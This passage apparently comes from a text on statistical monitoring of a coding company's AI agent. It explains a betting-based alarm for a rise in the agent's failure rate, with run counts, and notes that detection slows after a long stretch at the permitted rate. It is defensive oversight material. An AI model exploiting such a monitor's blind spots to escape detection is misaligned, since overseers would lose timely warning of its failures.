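The coding company can use a bet in the other direction, that the rate in use has risen above 0.5%, as an alarm. If the rate is 2% from the first day, the wealth reaches 20 after about 240 checked runs. But if the agent first does 1,000 runs at 0.5%, the bet loses nearly all its money, and the alarm then takes about 870 runs to go off after the rate rises to 2%. The company should therefore start a new bet at regular intervals and after every change to the agent, and divide the permitted rate of false alarms among the bets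 as it divides the error budget among successive versions.
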